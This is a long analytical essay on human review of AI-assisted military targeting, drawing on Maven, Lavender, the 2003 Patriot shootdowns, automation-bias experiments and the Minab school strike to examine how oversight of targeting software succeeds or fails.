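Maven brings most of these steps into one program. In March 2026 its developer, Palantir, posted a video in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed how Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Lyngaas quotes him as saying that staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Once a person approves a target, Maven can send the target's details and the order to fire directly to an artillery unit, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. This removes the risk of error in retyping the coordinates, but it also means that nobody has to reread the file between the approval and the firing.

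CSET compared 20 people using Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, in 2022 with the 2,000 who had done similar work during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reports that a CSET case study found the corps used AI to target artillery strikes as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history.

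The comparison measures labour. It doesn't show how many of the targets were right or what the other 1,980 people had been doing. If most of them were copying data from one system to another, the corps lost little by doing without them. If some knew the area and questioned doubtful entries, the corps lost part of its review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that users may cross-check less because they assume the software has already done so, and that leaders may underestimate the people and time that difficult judgments still need.

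An officer who approves a target needs current figures on how accurately the software identifies targets in the terrain and weather in question. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. The Pentagon has since added newer models, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy today.

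### The campaign against Iran

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was under way by 28 February 2026. It reportedly involved 1,000 attacks in its first 24 hours and, according to Stanley's sworn declaration in Task & Purpose, 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led US forces in the Middle East until 2025, said his command had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it against Iran.

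If the first two figures count the same thing and start at the same moment, the pace fell to about 330 targets a day after the first day. That would make sense if staffs had prepared the opening strikes long in advance. Kurilla's figure describes capacity, so US forces didn't necessarily attack 1,000 targets every day. None of the three figures measures how much the software contributed to each strike. Several sources told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Flagging a target could mean anything from finding a new building to confirming one that analysts had watched for years.

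Kurilla said the system attacked targets "dynamically", a term officers normally use for targets outside the advance plan. US air planning usually takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the first sortie, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the process can handle only a limited number of targets added late. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, wrote on X that AI can cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds.

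Shorter planning can make review better or worse. When planning takes three days, some of the intelligence behind a strike will be out of date by the end, so a faster process can give the commander fresher information. But during those three days, analysts with other images and officers from other units may see the plan and object. If planning takes an hour, someone has to arrange for them to review the plan, because there isn't time for them to come across it by chance.

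### Asking a language model to rank targets

In March 2026 a defence official told MIT Technology Review how the military might use generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots, to prioritise targets. According to *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions* (2026), staff might feed a list of possible targets into a system that the Pentagon was fielding for classified work, then ask it to analyse the information, rank the targets and recommend which to strike first. People would vet the answer. The official was describing a possible use and did not confirm that anyone had ranked targets this way in Iran.

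The risk of using software to rank targets depends on whether the targets have already been checked. If every target has gone through identification, the no-strike check and a damage estimate, a bad ranking mainly means that forces attack a less important target first. If the list includes unchecked possibilities, the ranking can make a weak one seem more credible than it is. An officer who reads that a building "should be struck first because it coordinates the northern sector" may forget that nobody has confirmed that it does. The Brennan Center warns that people are especially likely to accept persuasive but false analysis in the heat of war.

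Vetting a ranking of targets also takes different work from vetting a single target. The reviewer needs to know what the model was set to optimise, since the most valuable target, the easiest to reach and the most likely to move are often different. A simple test is to give the model the same targets in a different order and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, part of the ranking is arbitrary. The reviewer should also check the bottom of the list, because a model that misses one report may rank an urgent target last.

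Officials describe the purpose of such tools differently. A Pentagon official told SecurityWeek that they should help troops identify targets faster and so speed up strikes, while leaders of US Special Operations Command spoke of relieving people of routine tasks. If the tools save a staff two hours a day, commanders have to decide whether the staff spends that time checking its existing targets more carefully or adding more targets.

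### A time budget for reviewers

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real headquarters. A staff has 1,000 targets to review in a day and 20 reviewers, who each work one 12-hour shift. Together they have

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes,

or 14.4 minutes per target. The time shrinks quickly if the number of targets grows or if more people have to check each one:

| Targets per day | Reviewers who must check each target | Minutes per check |
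|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 2.4 |

To restore 14.4 minutes per check in the last row, the staff would need 120 reviewers.

Even the first row overstates the time reviewers would have. If meals, handovers and briefings take up a quarter of each shift, the time per target falls from 14.4 minutes to 10.8. Targets also arrive unevenly. With ten reviewers on duty at any time, a burst of 300 targets in two hours leaves 4 minutes for each. If one target in ten is hard enough to need an hour, the rest get about 9 minutes each, even if reviewers take no breaks.

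Whether 14 minutes is enough depends on the target. For an air base that analysts have studied for ten years, a reviewer may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. For a building that System C found this morning, the reviewer might spend 10 minutes reading reports, 10 watching drone footage and 5 on the phone to another analyst. At 25 minutes each, 20 reviewers can check 576 such buildings a day. If the software recommends 1,000, either the other 424 wait or the reviewers skip part of the work. Commanders should decide in advance that the remaining buildings will wait, because a tired officer with a growing queue is badly placed to make that decision.

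Requiring three reviewers can help or hurt, depending on how they divide the work. If one checks how the building is used, another checks the no-strike list and the damage estimate, and a third checks the legal basis, they may achieve more in 4.8 minutes each than one person could in 14.4 minutes. If all three skim the same summary, the target gets no more scrutiny than before, even though three people have signed off on it.

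### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most detailed public account of very short reviews is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation of Israel's war in Gaza, published in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, an AI system that they said scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and by their accounts reviewers mainly checked that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the people marked had been marked in error.

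The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.

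The two accounts differ over what Lavender is, but how much analysts checked matters more. A database that cross-references sources can also steer analysts towards the wrong person, and an AI score would do less harm if analysts investigated each person properly. The officers described the checks they did, while the military described the checks its rules required. Both descriptions could be true if officers under pressure didn't follow the rules. Interviews with six anonymous officers and a statement of the rules can't establish how common 20-second reviews were or how often officers broke the rules. Records of how long analysts spent on each file, which sources they opened and how many targets they rejected would help settle this, but no such records appear to be public.

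If the officers' account is accurate, the review could not have caught most of the likely errors. Confirming that the target is a man would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher who had inherited a militant's phone. Suppose 10 of every 100 people marked were marked by mistake, and 3 of those 10 are women. The check would remove the 3 women and leave 7 errors among 97 approved targets.

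The 20 reviewers in the time budget could review 43,200 people in a day if they spent 20 seconds on each, enough to cover the entire reported list. With 25 minutes per person, they would need more than two months to review the list.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe both Lavender and Maven as software that gathers intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, but note that such systems differ substantially. A system that marks people as targets needs different checks from one that ranks buildings. People move, share phones and have common names, so the reviewer has to establish who someone is as well as what they do. A strike on a person at home also endangers their family.

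### What a reviewer has to see

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI leaves people less time to intervene, Oliverio reports. Approval is worth more if the reviewer can see the evidence itself. For the building on System C's list, the file should show:

- the original images and reports, with the date of each;
- which reports come from the same source, so that three summaries of one intercept don't look like three confirmations;
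- evidence against the target, such as washing on a balcony or children at the door;
- the date of the no-strike list that staff used, and any earlier civilian use of the building;
- the assumptions behind the damage estimate, including the time of day;
- the alternatives that staff considered, including waiting;
- whatever has changed since the nomination.

Secrecy can prevent reviewers from checking where a report came from. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee that during the Iran war his troops used AI to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, so that drone operators could see it (reported by SecurityWeek). If the conversion removes a report's source, the reader can no longer tell whether the report is independent of the others. At a minimum, someone with access to the original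 should check this and note in the file that they have done so.

The reviewer also needs the power to refuse or postpone a strike, and enough time to use it. Lyngaas notes that commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from. Someone could test this by asking the approving officer, without warning, why staff believe that a building is a command post. If the officer can answer only that the software ranked it third, the officer hasn't reviewed the target.

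Records from many strikes can show whether officers' approvals were only a formality. An approval probably was if the officer never opened the evidence or approved forty targets in one minute. Other warning signs are identical reasons pasted into every file and approvals logged after the crew had released the weapon. If officers almost never refuse a target, that is harder to interpret, because the list may be good. To find out, a second team could re-examine a random sample of approved targets without seeing the software's ranking.

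A short review time has to be interpreted alongside the work that came before it. A commander who takes 20 seconds to approve a strike on a building can be making a real decision if three analysts have studied the building all morning. If the analysts also took 20 seconds each, four people have approved the strike after 80 seconds of work in total.

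## How well people catch the machine's mistakes

An officer with 25 minutes, the original images and the authority to refuse can still approve the wrong building. Output review protects people only if reviewers notice the software's mistakes, and experiments and accidents provide evidence of how often they do.

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead to errors of commission or omission. An officer who approves a strike on a school because System C ranked it third acts on a wrong recommendation, which is an error of commission. A soldier who overlooks a light aircraft because System A's console sounded no alarm makes an error of omission.

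The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

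Reviewers can also lose skills they no longer practise. An analyst who has spent two years checking System C's nominations may have forgotten how to find a command post without it, and will then struggle to tell when the system has picked the wrong building.

### Two experiments from 2024

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw an answer supposedly from a teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their own. The teammate's answer was right or wrong at random.

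The estimated probability of people switching answers after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. But the differences are modest, and the estimate for the best informed comes from few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background. Switching also wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

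For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered it carrying, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

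When the robot gave a different answer, people changed theirs 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in those rounds in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online. People who had first answered "civilian" changed their answer less often than those who had first answered "enemy", so the robot's answer was less likely to move people toward a strike than away from one.

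The participants had little to go on besides the robot's advice. Once the symbol had disappeared, they could not check their answers, and nobody told them which earlier answers had been right. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If those ratings had been correct, switching would have been sensible. The experiment shows that people readily assume an unproven machine is competent. It is weaker evidence about an officer who can open another image or phone another analyst, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real targeting.

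### Cadets and soldiers in newer studies

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check each aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

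The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. This information made almost no difference to how often the young members of the public switched.

Military education might explain these results, but Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to receive it, so they can't show that it does. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than chance.

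Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice.

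*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest recent study of military personnel. Its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of what appears to be the same research, describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human analyst rather than software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

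A comparison between two sources measures only relative trust. If soldiers approve 80% of the wrong targets that an analyst recommends and 70% of those that software recommends, they trust the software less but still approve most of its mistakes. An army also needs to know how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, regardless of the source.

Other work with military scenarios has also found that people doubt machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, participants questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices Battlefield* describes realistic simulations in which people may have given an AI tool's data no weight. But someone who distrusts a computer's moral advice may still believe it when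 it identifies a vehicle as a tank.

The newer studies make it hard to claim that soldiers automatically approve whatever software recommends. They don't show that review works in wartime either, since answering a 12-minute survey is very different from checking hundreds of files ten hours into a shift. Their results may also differ from those of the 2024 robot experiment more because of the task than because of the people. The cadets could check the easier aircraft for themselves, while the people advised by the robot had to rely on memory.

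Orders can also cause poor review. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, so staff can make errors even without any bias of their own. Citing later reporting, they suggest that the use of Lavender in Gaza reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, better training for analysts could not have fixed the problem on its own.

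### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An operator of the Patriot air-defence system must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 22 March, a US Army crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. The object was a British Tornado jet descending towards its base. The crew fired and killed both men on board.

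The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked the object with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

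The missing IFF reply gave the crew little new evidence, because Patriot's software already used the lack of a reply to classify objects as hostile missiles. Other units might have had better information about the Tornado, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The British board listed several contributory factors besides the IFF problems. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. Planners had set the aircraft's route home without accounting for the Patriot batteries. Army instructors had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software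 would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US investigation also found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for decades, helped investigate both shootdowns.

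On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to the official summary in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the officer only wanted to prepare and either did not know or forgot that the system would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

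An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there was enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby arrangement was a poor safeguard because an order that sounded like preparation removed the last human decision.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, found that IFF had performed very poorly, that air-defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks amid some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each attack. As with the truck detector in the city, even a low error rate could produce false targets when real ones were so rare. The board recommended more operator control and new software, displays and training.

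Automation bias partly explains the shootdowns, which people often cite as examples of it, because the Army had taught its crews to trust the system. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had no clear evidence against the symbol on their screen, and even a sceptical crew with the same equipment might well have fired. The crew that fired most needed a check that did not depend on the missing signal.

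Loss of skill also contributed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing in which officials said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army had reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success made people complacent.

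The Air Force overcorrected after the second accident by barring Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to wait for approval, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

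### Mistakes without AI

People also attack the wrong targets without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

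The mistake was harder to catch because every source supported the same conclusion. The radio messages could show that an enemy was nearby without showing that the people the snipers saw were that enemy. A platoon that expects an attack from one direction can see movement there as confirmation.

Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. For example, software could warn a commander that a friendly unit's last reported position lies inside the area he is about to attack. Ramos still opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a figure in a window might be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. His account supports using software to challenge people's decisions as well as people to check software. But a commander may treat the absence of a warning as permission to attack, which would be an error of omission.

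### When a person and a machine do better together

A person and a machine working together are not necessarily more accurate than one of them working alone. In the laboratory version of the robot experiment, people were right 72% of the time on their own, and the robot's random answers were right about half the time. People's accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed with them and should have stayed near 72% when it agreed, because they almost never changed their answers in that case. The robot disagreed in half the rounds, so the pair's overall accuracy was about 63%, better than the robot alone but worse than the person alone.

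A reviewer reduces total errors only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than right ones. As the software improves, the reviewer must get better at telling the two apart. Suppose System C makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and an officer catches half of the wrong ones. The officer removes 50 errors, but if they also reject 6% of the 900 right recommendations, they add 54. If only 10 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same officer would remove 5 errors and add about 59.

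However, the two kinds of error don't do equal harm. The army may lose a day if an officer wrongly rejects a command post as a target, but people die if the officer wrongly approves a family home. Review can therefore be worthwhile for System C even if it lowers overall accuracy. This is less true of System A, where rejecting a real drone can get soldiers killed.

A person and a machine work best together when they have different information or tend to make different mistakes. System C can compare thousands of images without getting tired, while an officer can learn from a local contact that the army moved out last week. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system that rarely needs them, because they must stay alert for long periods and then understand the whole situation within moments. For System A, a mechanical limit on where the gun can point may prevent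 more mistakes than a stop button and a trained soldier.

### Ways to strengthen review

One proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. An officer would read a building's file without seeing its rank, write down what they think the building is, and only then open System C's assessment. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments gave an answer first, and many still abandoned it, so this step does not prevent overtrust by itself. None of those experiments included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show whether the step helped. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they get the advice, or giving it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals, so the result may not apply to military review.

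Recording officers' first judgments also lets the army see how often they wrongly change their answers after seeing System C's assessment. If they change 60 of 100 answers, and later investigation finds that 40 of the changes were wrong, the army knows that it has a problem.

Displaying uncertainty may help if the figures are accurate. Of 100 buildings that System C marks as 90% likely to be command posts, about 90 should be command posts, and testers should check this separately for each kind of terrain. The cadets' response to the adviser's testing record suggests that military users can use such information, though the experiment did not show them a percentage. In the Israeli research, more detail made people more willing to rely on the software, which helps only when the software is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs encouraged users to check the output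 themselves, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. A link to the original image is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph explaining the model's confidence score.

An army could also measure vigilance by planting known false targets among the real ones, much as airport security projects pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied, so giving reviewers of an accurate system some planted errors to find might help them stay alert.

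None of the experiments above tested planted targets, and using only a few would give a rough estimate of how often an officer catches them. If an officer catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The planted files should include subtle errors, such as an outdated register, because officers will quickly learn to spot crude ones. The software must also prevent anyone from sending a planted target to a firing unit.

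The case for a second reviewer depends on that person judging independently of the first. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, two batteries reported the same nonexistent missile, and in Afghanistan the snipers and the machine-gun team agreed. The British inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the Tornado's attackers more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, which supports giving the second reviewer a different source of information. The second reviewer should also decide before hearing the first one's conclusion.

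The practical case for training on known failures is stronger, though the evidence is mixed. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong, showed them how to question its classifications, and added incidents like the shootdowns to their exercises. Hawley welcomed these changes but wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. A course on System C should therefore include failures that officers have not seen before, and officers should regularly rank buildings by hand to keep the skill.

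In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than those with almost none. If that knowledge caused the greater reliance, a short introduction to AI could do harm. Training also can't make up for a confusing interface. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

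Limiting reviewers' workload would give them time to use all of this. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with less visible aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A cap on the number of targets would not have helped those crews, but shorter shifts and regular exercises might have.

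For System C, commanders can base the cap on measured performance. If officers catch 80% of planted errors when they review 20 buildings a shift but only 50% when they review 60, the army has a reason to set the cap well below 60. Shereshevsky notes that the law of armed conflict permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets. A commander can therefore leave the remaining buildings for the next day, although some may be real command posts that keep directing attacks in the meantime.

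## Monitoring, renewed review and investigation of errors

A test with planted errors in March shows only how well officers reviewed System C's list at that time. By June, engineers may have retrained the software, the enemy may have moved its staffs into hotels, and most of the trained officers may have left. Someone therefore has to keep checking after approval, and keep records that investigators can use to explain a strike that goes wrong.

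### Watching a system in service

For weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 gives this work to the armed services and the Pentagon's research and testing officials, who must identify when a change in the design or operating environment calls for more tests. The operational test office sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. System C probably falls outside the directive, so its users would have to arrange similar monitoring themselves.

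System A's environment changes if a flying club opens 5 km from the base, and System B's changes if a nearby ally buys the same model of tank as the enemy. System C's data change whenever a reconnaissance unit moves its drones to another district. Changes in use, such as officers reading only the top of the list, are the hardest to see from headquarters, so someone has to sit with the officers for a shift to observe them.

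Monitoring also needs a sample size and a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose tests showed that 10% of System C's recommendations are wrong, and each week analysts who haven't seen the ranking investigate 50 recommendations picked at random. They should find about 5 errors, but chance alone will sometimes produce 7 or 8. If the army examines the software whenever the count reaches 10, it will have a false alarm about once in 40 weeks while the error rate is still 10%. If the rate doubles to 20%, the count will reach 10 in about 56% of weeks, so the army has a 91% chance of noticing within three weeks. With a sample of 10 a week and an alarm at 4 errors, the chance of noticing within three weeks is only about 32%.

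Three weeks is a long time in a war, so near misses matter too. A near miss is a mistake that someone catches before it does harm, such as when System A turns towards a light aircraft and a soldier presses the stop button in time. The soldier may think the safeguard worked and tell nobody. But if soldiers stop the gun in time on nine occasions out of ten, a base that has had nine near misses should expect to have had about one shootdown, so it would do better to investigate the first near miss. Soldiers will report near misses only if doing so doesn't get them into trouble.

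The department's AI principles call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. Orders must also name who may do this. A sensible arrangement would allow the soldier at the console to stop System A at once, the base commander to keep it off, and the programme manager to suspend every gun with the same software. Someone more senior should decide whether to switch it back on, and the decision should record what engineers changed. Suspending a system can also lead to deaths, as it might have in 2003 if Iraq had fired more missiles after the Air Force restricted Patriot. The suspension order should therefore state how the base will defend itself in the meantime.

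Certain changes to an autonomous weapon trigger a new senior review. For decision-support software, an article in The Cove suggests that Australia define when an updated, retrained or replaced model needs a new legal review. A model may have to be replaced suddenly, for reasons unrelated to its performance. According to the article, a US executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February 2026, and the two sides were still in court in April. A different language model makes different errors, even if the screen looks the same. The article also proposes tagging recommendations from a recently updated model. The tag wouldn't stop a strike, but it would require fuller records and could lead to a review afterwards.

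### What an investigator needs

An investigator who wants to know why officers approved the wrong building on System C's list needs at least these records:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their dates and sources | Whether the fault lay in the data or in the software |
| Software version and settings | Whether other headquarters have the same fault |
| The recommendation, with its score and rank | Whether the software or a person first proposed the target |
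| What the reviewer saw, including warnings | Whether a careful person could have noticed the mistake |
| Time spent, and which files the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer checked anything |
| The decision, with a name and a reason | Who decided, and on what grounds |

Engineers can often reproduce an error by giving the same inputs to the same version of a system. But a language model may answer the same question differently the second time, so the log has to contain its exact words. The log also has to show what was on the reviewer's screen, because the reviewer may not have seen a warning that took three clicks to reach. Storing this is not very difficult. At 100 megabytes per target, 1,000 targets a day produce 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Preventing tampering with the log is harder, and the staff who approved the strike should not be able to edit it.

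The Cove recommends that units keep a short record of each AI-assisted strike, naming the model, its confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Larger formations would then collect these records and look for patterns. The article adds that investigators should ask both whether the officer followed the procedure and whether the officer was still thinking clearly under the influence of the recommendation. The time and file records help investigators answer the second question, but aren't enough on their own.

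### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the southeast of the country. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) finds from satellite images, video and interviews that several munitions struck at least five buildings in a walled compound that held both a Revolutionary Guard base and the school. Nobody has established how many hit the school. Girls and boys studied there in separate rooms, though most reports call it a girls' school. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children.

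The best-supported casualty count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. It identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and estimates that 157 to 168 people died and 95 to 111 were injured. AP cited Iranian state media as reporting 168 dead in total, while CNN cited them as reporting 168 children and 14 adults dead, so one of these versions may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

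The Pentagon has published no findings. By 5 March, an initial military inquiry had concluded that US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Washington Post (2026) reported that Israel denied any part in the strike. Everything else publicly known about the cause comes from anonymous officials and press accounts of a report that remains secret.

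According to all those accounts, the intelligence was old. The school's building had once been part of the base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall between them appeared between 2013 and 2016, and Air Force Times notes that the school later had its own website. Investigators found that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the supposed naval facility had changed, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that nobody had connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

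A more serious allegation concerns the last weeks before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said the targeting platform displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If so, the people who approved the strikes had reason to doubt the data and went ahead anyway. The Pentagon hasn't confirmed this, and the sources may have had their own reasons for blaming commanders rather than intelligence staff.

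The evidence about AI's role is weaker and has changed over time. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were at fault, and that Claude doesn't create targets directly but helps Maven identify points of interest. In September, however, Bloomberg reported the findings of the internal investigation. A summary of that report in the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* (2026) lists excessive trust in AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and late updates of satellite images.

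These accounts can all be true. The building's military label was out of date by 2019 at the latest, before Claude existed, so the model can't have created it. But software could have picked the building from the database or moved it up a list, and staff could have assumed that the software had already checked the entry. "Excessive trust" might refer to any of these. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, note that public debate has focused mostly on whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. That question leaves out the possibility that an officer skipped a check because the screen looked complete.

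### The Pentagon's position and its critics

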